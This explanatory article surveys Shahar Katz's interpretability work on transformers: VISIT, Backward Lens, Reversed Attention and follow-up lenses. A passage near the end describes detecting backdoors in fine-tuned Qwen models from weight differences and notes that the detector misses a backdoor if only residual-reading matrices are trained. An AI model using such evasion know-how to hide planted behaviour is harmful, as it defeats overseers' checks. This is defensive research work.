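# Shahar Katz: research on interpreting language models and their gradients

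## Katz's studies and collaborators, and the visualisation tool VISIT

Shahar Katz (also spelled Shachar) is a computer scientist who studies what happens inside transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models contain millions or billions of weights, which are numbers set automatically during training. Nobody specifies what each weight is for, so interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards. Katz's best-known methods translate a model's internal vectors into words. The earlier work translated the vectors a model computes while making a prediction, and the later work translated those it computes during training.

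Katz took a master's degree at the Technion in Haifa under Yonatan Belinkov, who researches the interpretability and control of AI models, according to Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov*. Katz presented the thesis, *Visualizing and Interpreting the Semantic Information Flow of Transformers* (2023), at a seminar on 16 November 2023, and Technion's *PhD and MSc Theses* lists 2024 as the graduation year. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), a February 2024 preprint that interprets gradients as words, still lists Katz at the Technion. The other two authors, Mor Geva and Lior Wolf, were at Tel Aviv University. The paper won a best paper award at EMNLP 2024, a major conference on language processing. By December 2024, when *Reversed Attention* (Katz and Wolf, 2024) examined how attention layers learn, Katz had moved to Tel Aviv.

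In *Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation*, Lavon, Katz and Wolf (2025) used test runs of possible next lines to guide a model as it wrote programs. They described Katz's part as PhD research at Tel Aviv University. Later statements of Katz's degree or post are hard to find, as is any account, beyond the publication record, of how Katz came to interpretability.

Katz is first author of VISIT, *Backward Lens*, *Reversed Attention*, a 2025 paper on attention masking, and Self-Destruct, a 2026 safeguard against harmful output. The ACL Anthology's *Shahar Katz* page also lists two 2026 papers with other first authors: TensorLens, on analysing a whole transformer at once, and ERASE, on removing knowledge from a model. dblp's *Shahar Katz* page adds the code-generation paper, AlignTree (a defence against jailbreaks), and *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large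 Language Models* (2025), in which Ali, Katz and colleagues raised multiple-choice accuracy by switching off neurons tied to dataset-specific shortcuts. Wolf co-authored every paper after VISIT.

### Inside a transformer language model

A language model predicts how a text continues. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model which Katz used for most of their early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, or blocks. A vector that represents a token inside the model is called a hidden state. In the largest GPT-2, it has 1,600 entries.

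Each block adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, once from an attention layer and once from an MLP layer. The state is therefore a running sum of everything the blocks have contributed so far, which researchers call the residual stream.

The attention layer brings in information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's hidden state by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update the current token, it multiplies that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to that point. A softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, converts the products into attention scores. The layer then adds up the values, each weighted by its score:

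$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^\top}{\sqrt{d/h}}\right)V$$

Here $q$ is the current query, and $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values so far. The layer does this calculation $h$ times in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head works with vectors of length $d/h$, where $d$ is the length of a hidden state. The layer then joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies them by a fourth matrix, the output matrix $W_O$. The product goes into the residual stream.

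The MLP layer processes each token separately, through two matrices with a simple non-linear function $f$ between them:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = f(x\,FF_1)\,FF_2$$

Katz's papers call each column of $FF_1$ and each row of $FF_2$ a neuron. Each neuron has as many entries as a hidden state. Multiplying the hidden state with one neuron of $FF_1$ gives a single number, and applying $f$ to that number gives the activation, which sets how much of the matching $FF_2$ neuron the layer adds to its output. GPT-2 medium, a version with 355 million weights, has 24 blocks, each with 4,096 pairs of matching neurons. GPT-2 applies a layer norm before each attention layer and each MLP layer, which rescales the hidden state and applies some learned weights of its own.

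A language model computes a prediction in a forward pass. During training, this is followed by a backward pass, which starts from the error in the prediction and works through the layers in reverse. For each layer it produces a gradient, a matrix of how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Training then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

### The logit lens

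After the last block, GPT-2 applies one more layer norm, $ln_f$, and multiplies the result by a decoding matrix $D$. This yields one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied the same step to hidden states from the middle of the model and found that the results made sense. For any vector $x$ of the right length, the logit lens is

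$$LL(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(ln_f(x)\,D)$$

The output is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. In the earliest blocks, the top tokens are sometimes nonsense. Later blocks produce rough guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the model the eventual prediction is often near the top. One of nostalgebraist's examples is a sentence about a model with 175 billion parameters. The top prediction for the token after "175" was "million" partway through the model and a comma in the last blocks.

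The lens is not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its hidden states between blocks and still make the same predictions, and the lens would then return gibberish. According to nostalgebraist, GPT-2 does not do this because its blocks add to the hidden state and training favours many small changes over a few large ones. nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" as a caution, because a hidden state probably holds information that no ranking of tokens can show. Researchers still debate how far to trust the readings.

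### Reading the attention layer

Earlier studies had applied the lens to hidden states between blocks, to MLP neurons and to the fixed weights of attention. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) applied it to the values that attention heads retrieve from earlier tokens, which they call memory values and which change with the prompt. Other researchers had already trained corrections that improve the lens, but Katz and Belinkov kept the plain version. The trained versions work only on hidden states between blocks, and Katz and Belinkov wanted to see the model's intermediate predictions rather than match its final output as closely as possible.

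They compared vectors by the tokens that the lens ranks highest for each. The overlap score of two vectors is the share of their top $k$ tokens that appear in both lists:

$$I_k(x_1,x_2) = \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x_1) \cap \mathrm{top}_k(x_2)\,|}{k}$$

Katz and Belinkov set $k$ to 50, so two vectors with ten top tokens in common score 0.2. Two random vectors score about 0.002 on average, which makes even a modest overlap informative. A low score is harder to interpret because the measure treats two words with the same meaning as a mismatch, a weakness they acknowledge.

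Katz and Belinkov took their prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements that researchers use to study where models store facts. A typical prompt is "The capital of Norway is", which should continue with "Oslo". GPT-2 medium completes only about 8% of the prompts correctly and often continues with a word like "the". They therefore chose 100 prompts at random from the ones it completed correctly, and recorded the hidden states from the forward pass that produced each answer.

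Katz and Belinkov first applied the lens directly to the output of each attention head. The top tokens were unrelated to those of the attention layer's output, the block's output or the final prediction. They then multiplied each head's output by its part of the output matrix $W_O$ before applying the lens. This time, the overlap with those top tokens rose with depth, apart from a drop in the last few blocks. This implies that the vector inside a head is not yet in the space that the lens can decode. They interpret its entries as coefficients, each of which sets how much of one neuron of $W_O$ goes into the layer's output.

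Katz and Belinkov ranked the heads within each attention layer by the norm (length) of the vector they contribute. Only the few heads with the largest norms shared much vocabulary with the layer's output. Different heads have the largest norms on different prompts, so Katz and Belinkov describe attention as a gate that lets some associations into the residual stream and holds back others. Similarly, within each head, the top one to three memory values overlap with the head's output and the rest hardly do.

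Random CounterFact prompts gave almost the same curves, so these patterns do not depend on the choice of correct answers. A partial repeat on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, also gave similar curves. The patterns vary with depth, and overlap is low throughout the first four to six blocks.

The method did not work for queries and keys. Their top tokens had almost nothing in common with each other or with those of the values, even when Katz and Belinkov first multiplied queries by the key matrix and keys by the query matrix. One possible explanation is that a head matches on one kind of content and retrieves another, for instance with keys about sports and values about the weather. Another is that queries and keys are in a separate space, because the model never adds them to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov could not decide between the two. Their tool still labels queries and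 keys with words, based on a few suggestive examples, but users have less reason to trust those labels than the ones on values and heads.

### The flow graph

VISIT draws a single forward pass as a left-to-right graph. It runs the model on a prompt and stores the input and output of every matrix multiplication. Hidden states and neurons become nodes. An edge joins two nodes when the model multiplies one by the other or adds one into the other.

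A full graph of even a small GPT-2 would fill the screen with many thousands of nodes, so VISIT scores each edge and prunes the graph. If an edge represents multiplication by a coefficient, such as an attention score or a neuron's activation, its score is that coefficient. If it represents a sum, its score is the norm of the vector that the model adds. At each step, VISIT keeps the highest-scoring edges and removes nodes that have no edges left. It keeps all attention heads, but only the keys and values with the highest attention scores. In the output matrix and the MLP layer, it keeps only the neurons whose coefficients are largest in absolute value.

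Each node's label is its top token under the logit lens, and its colour shows how high the node ranks the model's final prediction or another token the user chooses. Wider edges have higher scores.

Katz and Belinkov illustrate the result with the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". In the graph of one attention block, the incoming hidden state gives "Tokyo" a probability below 1%. After the layer norm, its top token is "London", another capital. The two largest heads are labelled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". One of the memory values comes from the input token "Japan", and its top tokens are close to the final answer. One of the most active neurons in the output matrix has tokens that have little to do with the answer, but its coefficient is negative, so the block subtracts it. The outgoing hidden state gives "Tokyo" a probability of 25%. Katz and Belinkov conclude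 that the block combines a Japanese head and a city head into the name of a Japanese city.

A second example, "Buenos Aires is the capital of", follows the same pattern. Block 8 of GPT-2 small raises "Argentina" from below 1% to around 63%. The widest edge leads back to head 11, and from there to a memory value that the token "Aires" produced. That value's top four tokens include "Argentine" and "Argentina". In both examples, however, the percentages come from applying the lens to a hidden state partway through the model. Katz and Belinkov did not remove the heads to see whether the answer would change.

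The pruning adds further uncertainty because it assumes that the most active neurons decide the prediction, which Katz and Belinkov support only with examples. They concede that less active neurons may matter too, and that a graph without them could mislead. The graph would leave out small contributions from many neurons, even if they all pointed the same way.

VISIT can run GPT-2 medium on a personal computer without a graphics card. The first release covered the GPT-2 family and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The code's description on Ecosyste.ms' *VISIT* page also lists GPT-Neo and Llama 2 7B.

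### Case studies

Katz and Belinkov checked the graph against a 2022 study in which Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". By intervening in the model and measuring the effect on its output, Wang's group had identified "Name Mover Heads", which copy the name "Mary" towards the output, and "Negative Name Mover Heads", which lower the name's score.

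Katz and Belinkov ran the same sentence through the same model. In their graph, the Name Mover Heads have "Mary" among their top tokens, while a Negative Name Mover Head in layer 10 ranks "Mary" last in the entire vocabulary. Unlike the earlier table of head effects, the graph shows that the negative head gets its content from the memory value of the token "Mary" itself. It also shows that the attention layer as a whole gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", which gets about 2%, but "Mary" reaches almost 93% once the model adds this output to the residual stream.

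The match with Wang's group is the best support in the paper for the graph's readings, because that group's earlier results came from interventions. But the comparison covers only one sentence, and Katz and Belinkov knew beforehand which heads to look for. They present the tool as a quick way to find candidates for intervention experiments, not as a replacement for them.

Katz and Belinkov next studied layer norm, which most researchers regard as a device for numerical stability. They applied the lens to hidden states just before and just after it, using the CounterFact data. Function words such as "the", "a" and "not" lost the most probability, and content words such as "Microsoft" and "subsidiaries" gained the most. In layer 15, the first layer norm removed "the", "not" and "a" from the ten most probable tokens and brought in "Redmond" and "downtown". Random vectors showed a different pattern.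 Katz and Belinkov therefore call layer norm a semantic filter that changes which tokens the attention and MLP layers receive.

That description fits some layers better than others. In layer 5, the tokens that lose the most probability are nearly all function words and punctuation. By layer 17 they include "Google", "Germany" and "company", and in layer 23 "English", "Russian" and "German". Late in the model, the norm also lowers the probability of content words that are already prominent.

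Katz and Belinkov made their last finding by looking through many graphs, where the same few neurons in the second MLP matrix kept appearing, whatever the prompt. A count on the CounterFact data confirmed this: in each of layers 18 to 23, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active of 4,096 more than 85% of the time. In each of these layers, the lens translates at least one such neuron into function words, which are never the right answer to these prompts. The neurons have unusually large norms, but the lens gives them a more even probability distribution over the vocabulary than typical neurons, so they probably do little to favour any particular token.

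A few entries account for most of that size (three in layer 19). This links the neurons to the "rogue dimensions" that others had already described, a few positions in hidden states with extremely large values. Earlier work had found that ignoring those positions makes hidden states easier to compare, but that removing them from a model makes it perform much worse. Katz and Belinkov suggest that the always-active neurons act as a kind of bias, adding a roughly constant vector to the residual stream, so they named them "regularization neurons".

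The name is a hypothesis, and Katz and Belinkov did not run the obvious test of switching the neurons off. They used no causal methods in the paper and left them to future work, along with the question of whether the findings hold beyond English, GPT-style models and short factual statements.

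## Backward Lens: reading gradients as words

After VISIT, Katz and colleagues applied the logit lens to the backward pass to describe in words what a training step adds to the weights. As far as they knew, nobody had translated a language model's gradients into tokens before. One practical obstacle is the size of the gradients. In GPT-2 medium, the gradient of a single MLP matrix has 4,096 neurons, so applying the lens to each would produce 4,096 token rankings.

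### Why a few vectors are enough

Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get an output $z = xW$. During the backward pass, the layer receives a vector $\delta$, which holds how much the error $L$ would change if each entry of $z$ changed slightly. Katz's papers call it the vector-Jacobian product, or VJP, and "error signal" is a plainer name. It is the backward pass's counterpart of a hidden state. When one layer feeds directly into the next, the error signal moves back by one multiplication:

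$$\delta^{l} = \delta^{l+1}\,(W^{l+1})^\top$$

The weight in row $a$ and column $b$ of $W$ multiplies the input entry $x[a]$ and contributes to the output entry $z[b]$. A slight change to that weight therefore changes the error in proportion to $x[a]\,\delta[b]$. The table of all these products is the outer product of the two vectors, and it is the layer's gradient:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = x^\top \delta$$

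Every row of this matrix is a multiple of $\delta$, and every column is a multiple of $x$. The matrix thus has rank 1, where the rank is the number of independent directions among its rows. A prompt of $n$ tokens sends $n$ inputs through the same weights, and their contributions add up:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^\top \delta_i$$

A sum of $n$ matrices of rank 1 has rank at most $n$. Other researchers had noticed that these gradients have low rank, but they had not explained why for a whole prompt or predicted what the rank would be.

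GPT-2 splits "Lionel Messi plays for" into six tokens, so six inputs and six error signals determine all 4,096 neurons of each gradient. The lens accepts only vectors as long as a hidden state. In $FF_1$ the inputs $x_i$ have that length, and in $FF_2$ the error signals $\delta_i$ do. Neuron $j$ of each gradient is a weighted sum of those vectors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial FF_1}[j] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i[j]\,x_i \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial FF_2}[j] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i[j]\,\delta_i$$

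Katz and colleagues checked the rank on 100 random CounterFact prompts, using GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. In every layer but the last, the rank equalled the number of tokens more than 98.5% of the time and otherwise fell short by one or two. In the last layer the rank was 1, as they had predicted. The error depends only on the prediction after the final token, and earlier tokens can influence that prediction only through attention. No attention layer follows the last MLP layer, so the earlier tokens' error signals there are zero.

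### How the target word gets into the gradient

The experiments concern model editing, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a chosen new answer to a prompt. The error is $-\log p[t]$, where $p[t]$ is the probability that the model gives to the target token $t$. Its error signal at the model's output has one entry per token in the vocabulary:

$$\delta[k] = \begin{cases} p[k] - 1 & \text{if } k = t \\ p[k] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

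Take a vocabulary of three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and make the third one the target. The entries are then 0.7, 0.2 and −0.9. The backward pass next multiplies them by the transposed decoding matrix $D^\top$. Each column of $D$ is the embedding of one token, the vector that represents the token at the model's output. With embeddings $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, the result is

$$0.7\,e_1 + 0.2\,e_2 - 0.9\,e_3$$

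Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the weights, after multiplying it by a small positive number $\eta$, the learning rate:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The subtraction reverses the signs, so it adds the target's embedding and removes those of the other two tokens, mostly that of the model's current top prediction. For the error signals of $FF_2$, the update therefore promotes the tokens that the lens ranks as least probable and suppresses those it ranks as most probable. Words related to the target also tend to appear near the bottom of the ranking, because their embeddings are similar.

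Since each block adds to the residual stream, a copy of this first error signal reaches every earlier MLP layer at the last token, mixed with contributions from the blocks in between. The error reaches the other tokens only through attention, so they don't receive a direct copy. Katz and colleagues left layer norms, bias vectors and some other components out of the derivation, so it holds only approximately in a real model.

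### Imprint and shift

Katz and colleagues then worked out what happens if the model processes the same token again after the update. Neuron $j$ of $FF_1$ now gives

$$x \cdot FF_1[j] \;-\; \eta\,\|x\|^2\,\delta[j]$$

The first term is the old value. The second can be positive or negative, so the update turns some neurons up and others down by adding a copy of the input to each neuron's weights or subtracting one. "Backward Lens" calls this step the "imprint" because the layer then responds differently to inputs like the one it just processed.

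In $FF_2$, neuron $j$ contributes its weights multiplied by its activation $x[j]$. After the update, the contribution is

$$x[j]\,FF_2[j] \;-\; \eta\,(x[j])^2\,\delta$$

A square is never negative, so every active neuron moves the output away from $\delta$, towards the target. If a neuron's activation is positive, the update adds the target's embedding to its weights. If it is negative, the update subtracts the embedding, and multiplying by the negative activation turns the subtraction into an addition. This step is the "shift". The proof is for one token at a time, but in a longer prompt, each token's update also changes the output for other tokens with similar inputs.

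GPT-2 medium continues "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Barcelona", and Katz and colleagues edited it to answer "Paris". In layer 14, the top tokens for the $FF_1$ input at "for" are "Team" and "team", and those for the input at "plays" are "football" and "golf". The update imprints these input vectors on $FF_1$. In $FF_2$, the two lowest tokens for the error signal at "for" are versions of "Paris", and the third lowest is "Copenhagen".

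They also applied the lens to all 4,096 neurons of the $FF_2$ gradient, to check whether the six vectors had missed anything. The neurons with the largest norms were almost identical, up to sign, to the error signal at "for". The smallest gave a comma, "the" and "and", which is what the lens produces for a vector of zeros. The error signal at "Messi" is one of the two largest in this layer, with the same norm as the one at "for" (0.165), but it has no clear reading. Its lowest tokens are the fragments "vu", "igmat" and "tain".

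For the same edit in Llama 2 7B, "Paris" ranks second from the bottom at the last token, just above an empty token. "Barcelona" ranks at the top in the upper half of the model, joined by "Argentina" in the final layers. The update therefore removes the old answer, "Barcelona", while adding the new one, "Paris". The target is not always so prominent. When the researchers changed the answer to "Eddy Cue is employed by" from "Apple" to "BBC", "BBC" ranked third from the bottom at the last token.

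To find where training changes the model most, Katz and colleagues averaged the norms of the error signals in GPT-2 XL. The averages were large at the tokens of the prompt's subject (here "Lionel Messi") in the early layers, and at the last token around the second quarter of the layers. Elsewhere they were close to zero. The researchers suggest that the early updates change what attention later carries from the subject to the end of the prompt, but they did not test this.

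At the last token, the error signal placed the target among the least probable tokens in nearly every layer, and this also held for GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. The first few layers were less clear. Some of the poor readings come from vectors with tiny norms, which the lens treats almost like zero. Scaling the vectors to a standard length first recovered the target word in many of these cases.

### Forward pass shifting

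If the shift mostly adds the target's embedding, it should be possible to make the edit without computing a gradient at all. Katz and colleagues tested this with a method they call forward pass shifting. They run the prompt once and record the last token's input to one $FF_2$ matrix, $x_n$. They then look up the target's embedding $D^\top[t]$ and change the matrix directly:

$$FF_2 \leftarrow FF_2 + \eta\,x_n^\top D^\top[t]$$

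For GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they chose layer 35 and a learning rate of 0.24 after trying several of each. On 1,000 CounterFact samples, they compared the method with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer and with three specialised editing methods. ROME calculates a rank-1 change to one MLP layer, MEMIT spreads a change over several layers, and MEND trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits.

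| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Paraphrases (%) | Neighbouring prompts (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.2 | 93.6 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 0 | 96.4 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 199.8 |
| Fine-tuning, layer 35 | 100.0 | 46.1 | 5.6 | 103.4 |
| MEND | 71.4 | 17.6 | 7.7 | 95.0 |
| ROME | 99.4 | 71.9 | 10.9 | 137.4 |
| MEMIT | 79.4 | 40.7 | 11.0 | 93.6 |
| Forward pass shifting | 99.4 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 93.7 |

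The first two columns show how often the model answers with the new target. The third measures specificity, which is how often the model still correctly answers related prompts that the edit should not affect. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

Katz and colleagues describe their method, forward pass shifting, as "on par" with the best editing methods. This is accurate only for the edited prompt, where it equals ROME and beats MEND and MEMIT. ROME carries the new fact over to paraphrases far more often, and it leaves neighbouring prompts almost untouched, while forward pass shifting cuts correct answers there by nearly half. The paper reports both shortfalls, the one on neighbouring prompts mainly in an appendix, but its conclusion repeats "on par" without mentioning them. Forward pass shifting has an advantage in perplexity, which it barely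 changes. ROME's average perplexity is much worse, with a spread so large that a few badly damaged models probably account for it.

The formula helps explain the poor specificity. For any other prompt with activations $x'$, the edit adds the target's embedding in proportion to the overlap between $x'$ and $x_n$. A question about another footballer is likely to activate many of the same neurons, so the edit pushes its answer towards "Paris" too. Katz and colleagues suggest a similar cause. They present the method as a case study and warn that such benchmarks can fail to distinguish a real change of knowledge from a shift in output.

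Fine-tuning layer 35 is a better comparison for the paper's theory than ROME. Its scores on paraphrases and neighbouring prompts are close to those of forward pass shifting. Forward pass shifting, which makes its update from one input and one embedding, thus reproduces most of what fine-tuning does to that layer, including its faults.

### How far the readings hold

The logit lens is weakest in early layers, and Katz and colleagues accept that this limits their method. They do not know whether error signals there are in the same space as the output embeddings or need a further transformation first.

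Critics of the lens also argue that its readings may only correlate with a model's behaviour, without showing what causes it. Katz and colleagues reply that, at least in the later layers, training puts token embeddings directly into the weights. Their derivation supports this claim more firmly than any comparable argument supports reading the forward pass. The support is strongest at the last token, which receives the first error signal directly. Forward pass shifting adds evidence from an intervention, but this evidence is fairly weak. The decoding matrix scores a hidden state by how well it matches each embedding, so adding the embedding of "Paris" late in the model would probably make "Paris" more likely however the model stores facts.

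A larger limitation is that these experiments cover only one prompt, one step and plain gradient descent, unlike ordinary training. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. The error signals stay the same, but the rescaled update may no longer have low rank. Training also combines many prompts in each step. Once a batch contains more tokens than a hidden state has entries (1,024 in GPT-2 medium), the number of tokens no longer limits the gradient's rank. And when developers train a model from scratch, the embeddings keep changing.

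*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) cautions that an error signal gives the direction in which a direct change to a hidden state would affect the error most, but training changes the weights instead. The actual change at one token therefore also depends on the error signals of the other tokens.

Some later papers cite the method without testing it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) mentions that researchers have applied the logit lens to gradients, among other things, and *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes the method as the logit lens in reverse. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* comes closer to the missing case of full training because it tries to interpret gradients throughout the training of small three-layer models.

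The most relevant evidence on longer training comes from Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. Instead of gradients, they translated the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which is the sum of all the updates. Each model was a version of Qwen3.5-4B with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. With an improved lens, the first ten tokens their method produced included a word naming the behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. The improved lens beat the plain logit lens in all 12.

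Petrowitsch and colleagues found that matrices that write to the residual stream, as $FF_2$ does, revealed the backdoor's behaviour, while those that read from it, as $FF_1$ does, pointed to the trigger in some of the backdoors. This is roughly consistent with imprint and shift, which puts inputs in the first matrix and targets in the second, but it does not prove the mechanism. The method is also easy to evade, because it misses a backdoor if only the matrices that read from the residual stream are trained.

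### The logit lens and its successors

By 2026 the weaknesses of the plain logit lens were well documented. The main one, according to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), is that middle layers may not share the output's vector space, a concern nostalgebraist had also raised. The lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that even where the lens works, later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and the model may rely on information that never ranks highly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) deals with vectors that change a model's behaviour even though the lens cannot decode them. An unreadable error signal, like the one at "Messi", may therefore still matter.

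The tuned lens, a trained correction from 2023, tends to skip intermediate steps and give the final answer too early. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They used backpropagation to measure how a small change to a hidden state in layer $\ell$ affects the final hidden states, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging over 1,000 prompts gave one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, which they apply before the usual output step:

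$$JL(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(ln_f(x\,J_\ell)\,D)$$

If $J_\ell$ leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the logit lens. The J-lens is also closely related to the error signals in Katz's work. For each token, it has a vector that shows how, on average, changes to a hidden state affect that token's score. An error signal is a weighted sum of such vectors for one prompt, with the probabilities from the three-token example as weights. This suggests that error signals in early layers need a correction before anyone compares them with output embeddings, a question Katz's group left open.

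Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment, reproduced the core findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* attributes much of the J-lens's advantage to its inclusion of later tokens, since a model often retrieves a fact well before it needs to state it. Nanda was also persuaded by experiments in which swapping one concept's vector for another changed the model's answer, causal evidence that the logit lens mostly lacks. Nanda still expects the J-lens to miss things and give many false positives, and would use it mainly to generate hypotheses.

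Early layers remain a problem for the J-lens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it works best between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. It also handles single tokens better than concepts that take several. *U-Space* (2026) reports that a variant called the R-lens, which limits the errors that build up during the backward pass, gives cleaner readings of earlier layers.

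Other methods have a language model describe a vector in sentences. Barez and colleagues warn that these descriptions can come from a shortcut, in which the model reconstructs the original prompt and guesses from that.

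## Reversed Attention and other work on the attention mechanism

*Backward Lens* dealt with the MLP layers. Katz and Wolf then studied the attention layers to find out which tokens a head learns to attend to during training. VISIT had found that the logit lens gives no clear readings for queries and keys. Katz and Wolf instead examined a matrix that the backward pass already computes, with one entry for each pair of tokens in the prompt, and named it Reversed Attention.

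### How the backward pass produces an attention map

Let $A_j$ be the row of attention scores that a head gives token $j$. The backward pass starts from the error signal $\delta_j$ at the output of the attention layer. It multiplies this by the transposed output matrix of the head, then by the transposed values:

$$\tilde e_j = \delta_j\,W_O^\top V^\top$$

The result has one number per token, an error score, which says how the error would change if token $j$ attended slightly more to that token. In a softmax, however, one score can rise only if others fall. The backward pass therefore compares each error score with the average of the row, weighted by attention:

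$$r_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d/h}}\;A_j \odot \left(\tilde e_j - \tilde e_j \cdot A_j\right)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the dot product $\tilde e_j \cdot A_j$ is the weighted average, a single number. The rows $r_j$ form the Reversed Attention matrix $R$, which, like the forward attention matrix, has a row for each query and a column for each key. Forward attention is zero for tokens after the query, and each entry of $r_j$ has the matching entry of $A_j$ as a factor, so $R$ is zero there too and both matrices are triangular.

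Suppose a row has attention scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and error scores of 1, 0 and −2. The average of the error scores, weighted by attention, is 0.5 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.1. Without the constant scale factor, the Reversed Attention row is 0.45, −0.03 and −0.42. It sums to zero, while a row of forward attention sums to one.

Each entry of $R$ measures how the error would change if the product of a query and a key rose slightly. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so training raises the product where the entry is negative. Subtracting the example row directly from the pre-softmax scores would change the attention from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33.

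Training changes the query and key matrices. The error signal for a query is the sum of the keys, weighted by its row of $R$, and the error signal for a key is the sum of the queries, weighted by its column. A negative entry therefore moves the query and the key towards each other. One passage in the preprint's main text attributes this effect to positive entries, while a figure caption and the appendix attribute it to negative ones. The derivation supports the caption and the appendix.

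The calculation was not new. *FlashAttention* (2022), which describes a faster way to compute attention, includes the same softmax step in its account of the standard backward pass. As far as Katz and Wolf knew, they were the first to read the result as an attention map. Agarwal (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, later analysed how training reshapes attention scores through an "advantage-based" gradient.

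One weakness of $R$ is that it gives little information about tokens that a head currently ignores, even if attending to them would help, because each entry contains the current attention score as a factor.

### Two examples

Katz and Wolf gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Cherry tomato is a type of", with "tomato" as the target. Most heads had a Reversed Attention map close to zero. They examined the head with the second-largest norm, which is in layer 11. In the forward pass, this head attends mostly to the first token, a line break, as heads in language models often do by default. Its Reversed Attention is concentrated in the row for "of" and the column for "tomato", so the update would make the head retrieve more from "tomato" when the model processes "of". When they changed the target to "cherry", the strong entry moved to "Cherry".

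Given the prompt "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of", GPT-2 XL predicts "Florence". One head in layer 30 attends to both countries. When the target is "Paris", the head's Reversed Attention is negative for "France" and positive for "Italy", and the signs switch when the target is "Rome". The forward attention map is the same in both cases. Katz and Wolf caution that Reversed Attention maps show how training would change a head, which may differ from what the head normally does.

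### Ranking attention heads

Katz and Wolf next tested whether the heads with large Reversed Attention maps are the ones that matter for the prediction. They used 21 simple tasks. Six stated the question in words, such as "The capital city of Sierra Leone is", and the other 15 gave the model pairs of questions and answers from which it had to infer the rule. For each task, they ranked the heads by the norm of their maps, averaged over 25 examples. They then switched off all the heads and switched them back on in order of rank. They scored the ranking by the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of active heads, which is larger when the useful heads come first.

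Their main comparison was with causal mediation, which changes one component during the forward pass and measures the effect on the output. In the version below, they set each head's output to zero in turn. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on six of the tasks, with one or five worked examples in the prompt:

| Task | Causal mediation, one example | Reversed Attention, one example | Causal mediation, five examples | Reversed Attention, five examples |
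|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| First word alphabetically | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Middle word of three | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Capitals of countries | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Next item in a series | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Sports of athletes | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Reversed Attention did best on all six tasks with five examples, but the full results are closer. Causal mediation was slightly ahead on capitalising words (0.52 against 0.50) and on past tenses (0.68 against 0.65). With ten examples, causal mediation was well ahead on capitals (0.55 against 0.40). It also did better when the prompt had no examples and GPT-2 XL could rarely do the task. Katz and Wolf conclude that Reversed Attention is competitive when the model can already answer.

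A cruder baseline in the paper's appendix weakens the result somewhat. It switches the heads on from the last layer to the first, without analysing the model, and scored 0.07 on antonyms with one example and 0.24 with five. Reversed Attention only matched this with one example and beat it by 0.08 with five, so some of its success may come from favouring late layers.

Reversed Attention's clearest advantage is that it takes less computation. It needs one forward and one backward pass per example, while causal mediation needs a forward pass for every attention head, and GPT-2 XL has 1,200. Katz and Wolf did not compare Reversed Attention with other gradient-based rankings, which they acknowledge might do as well or better.

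### Attention patching

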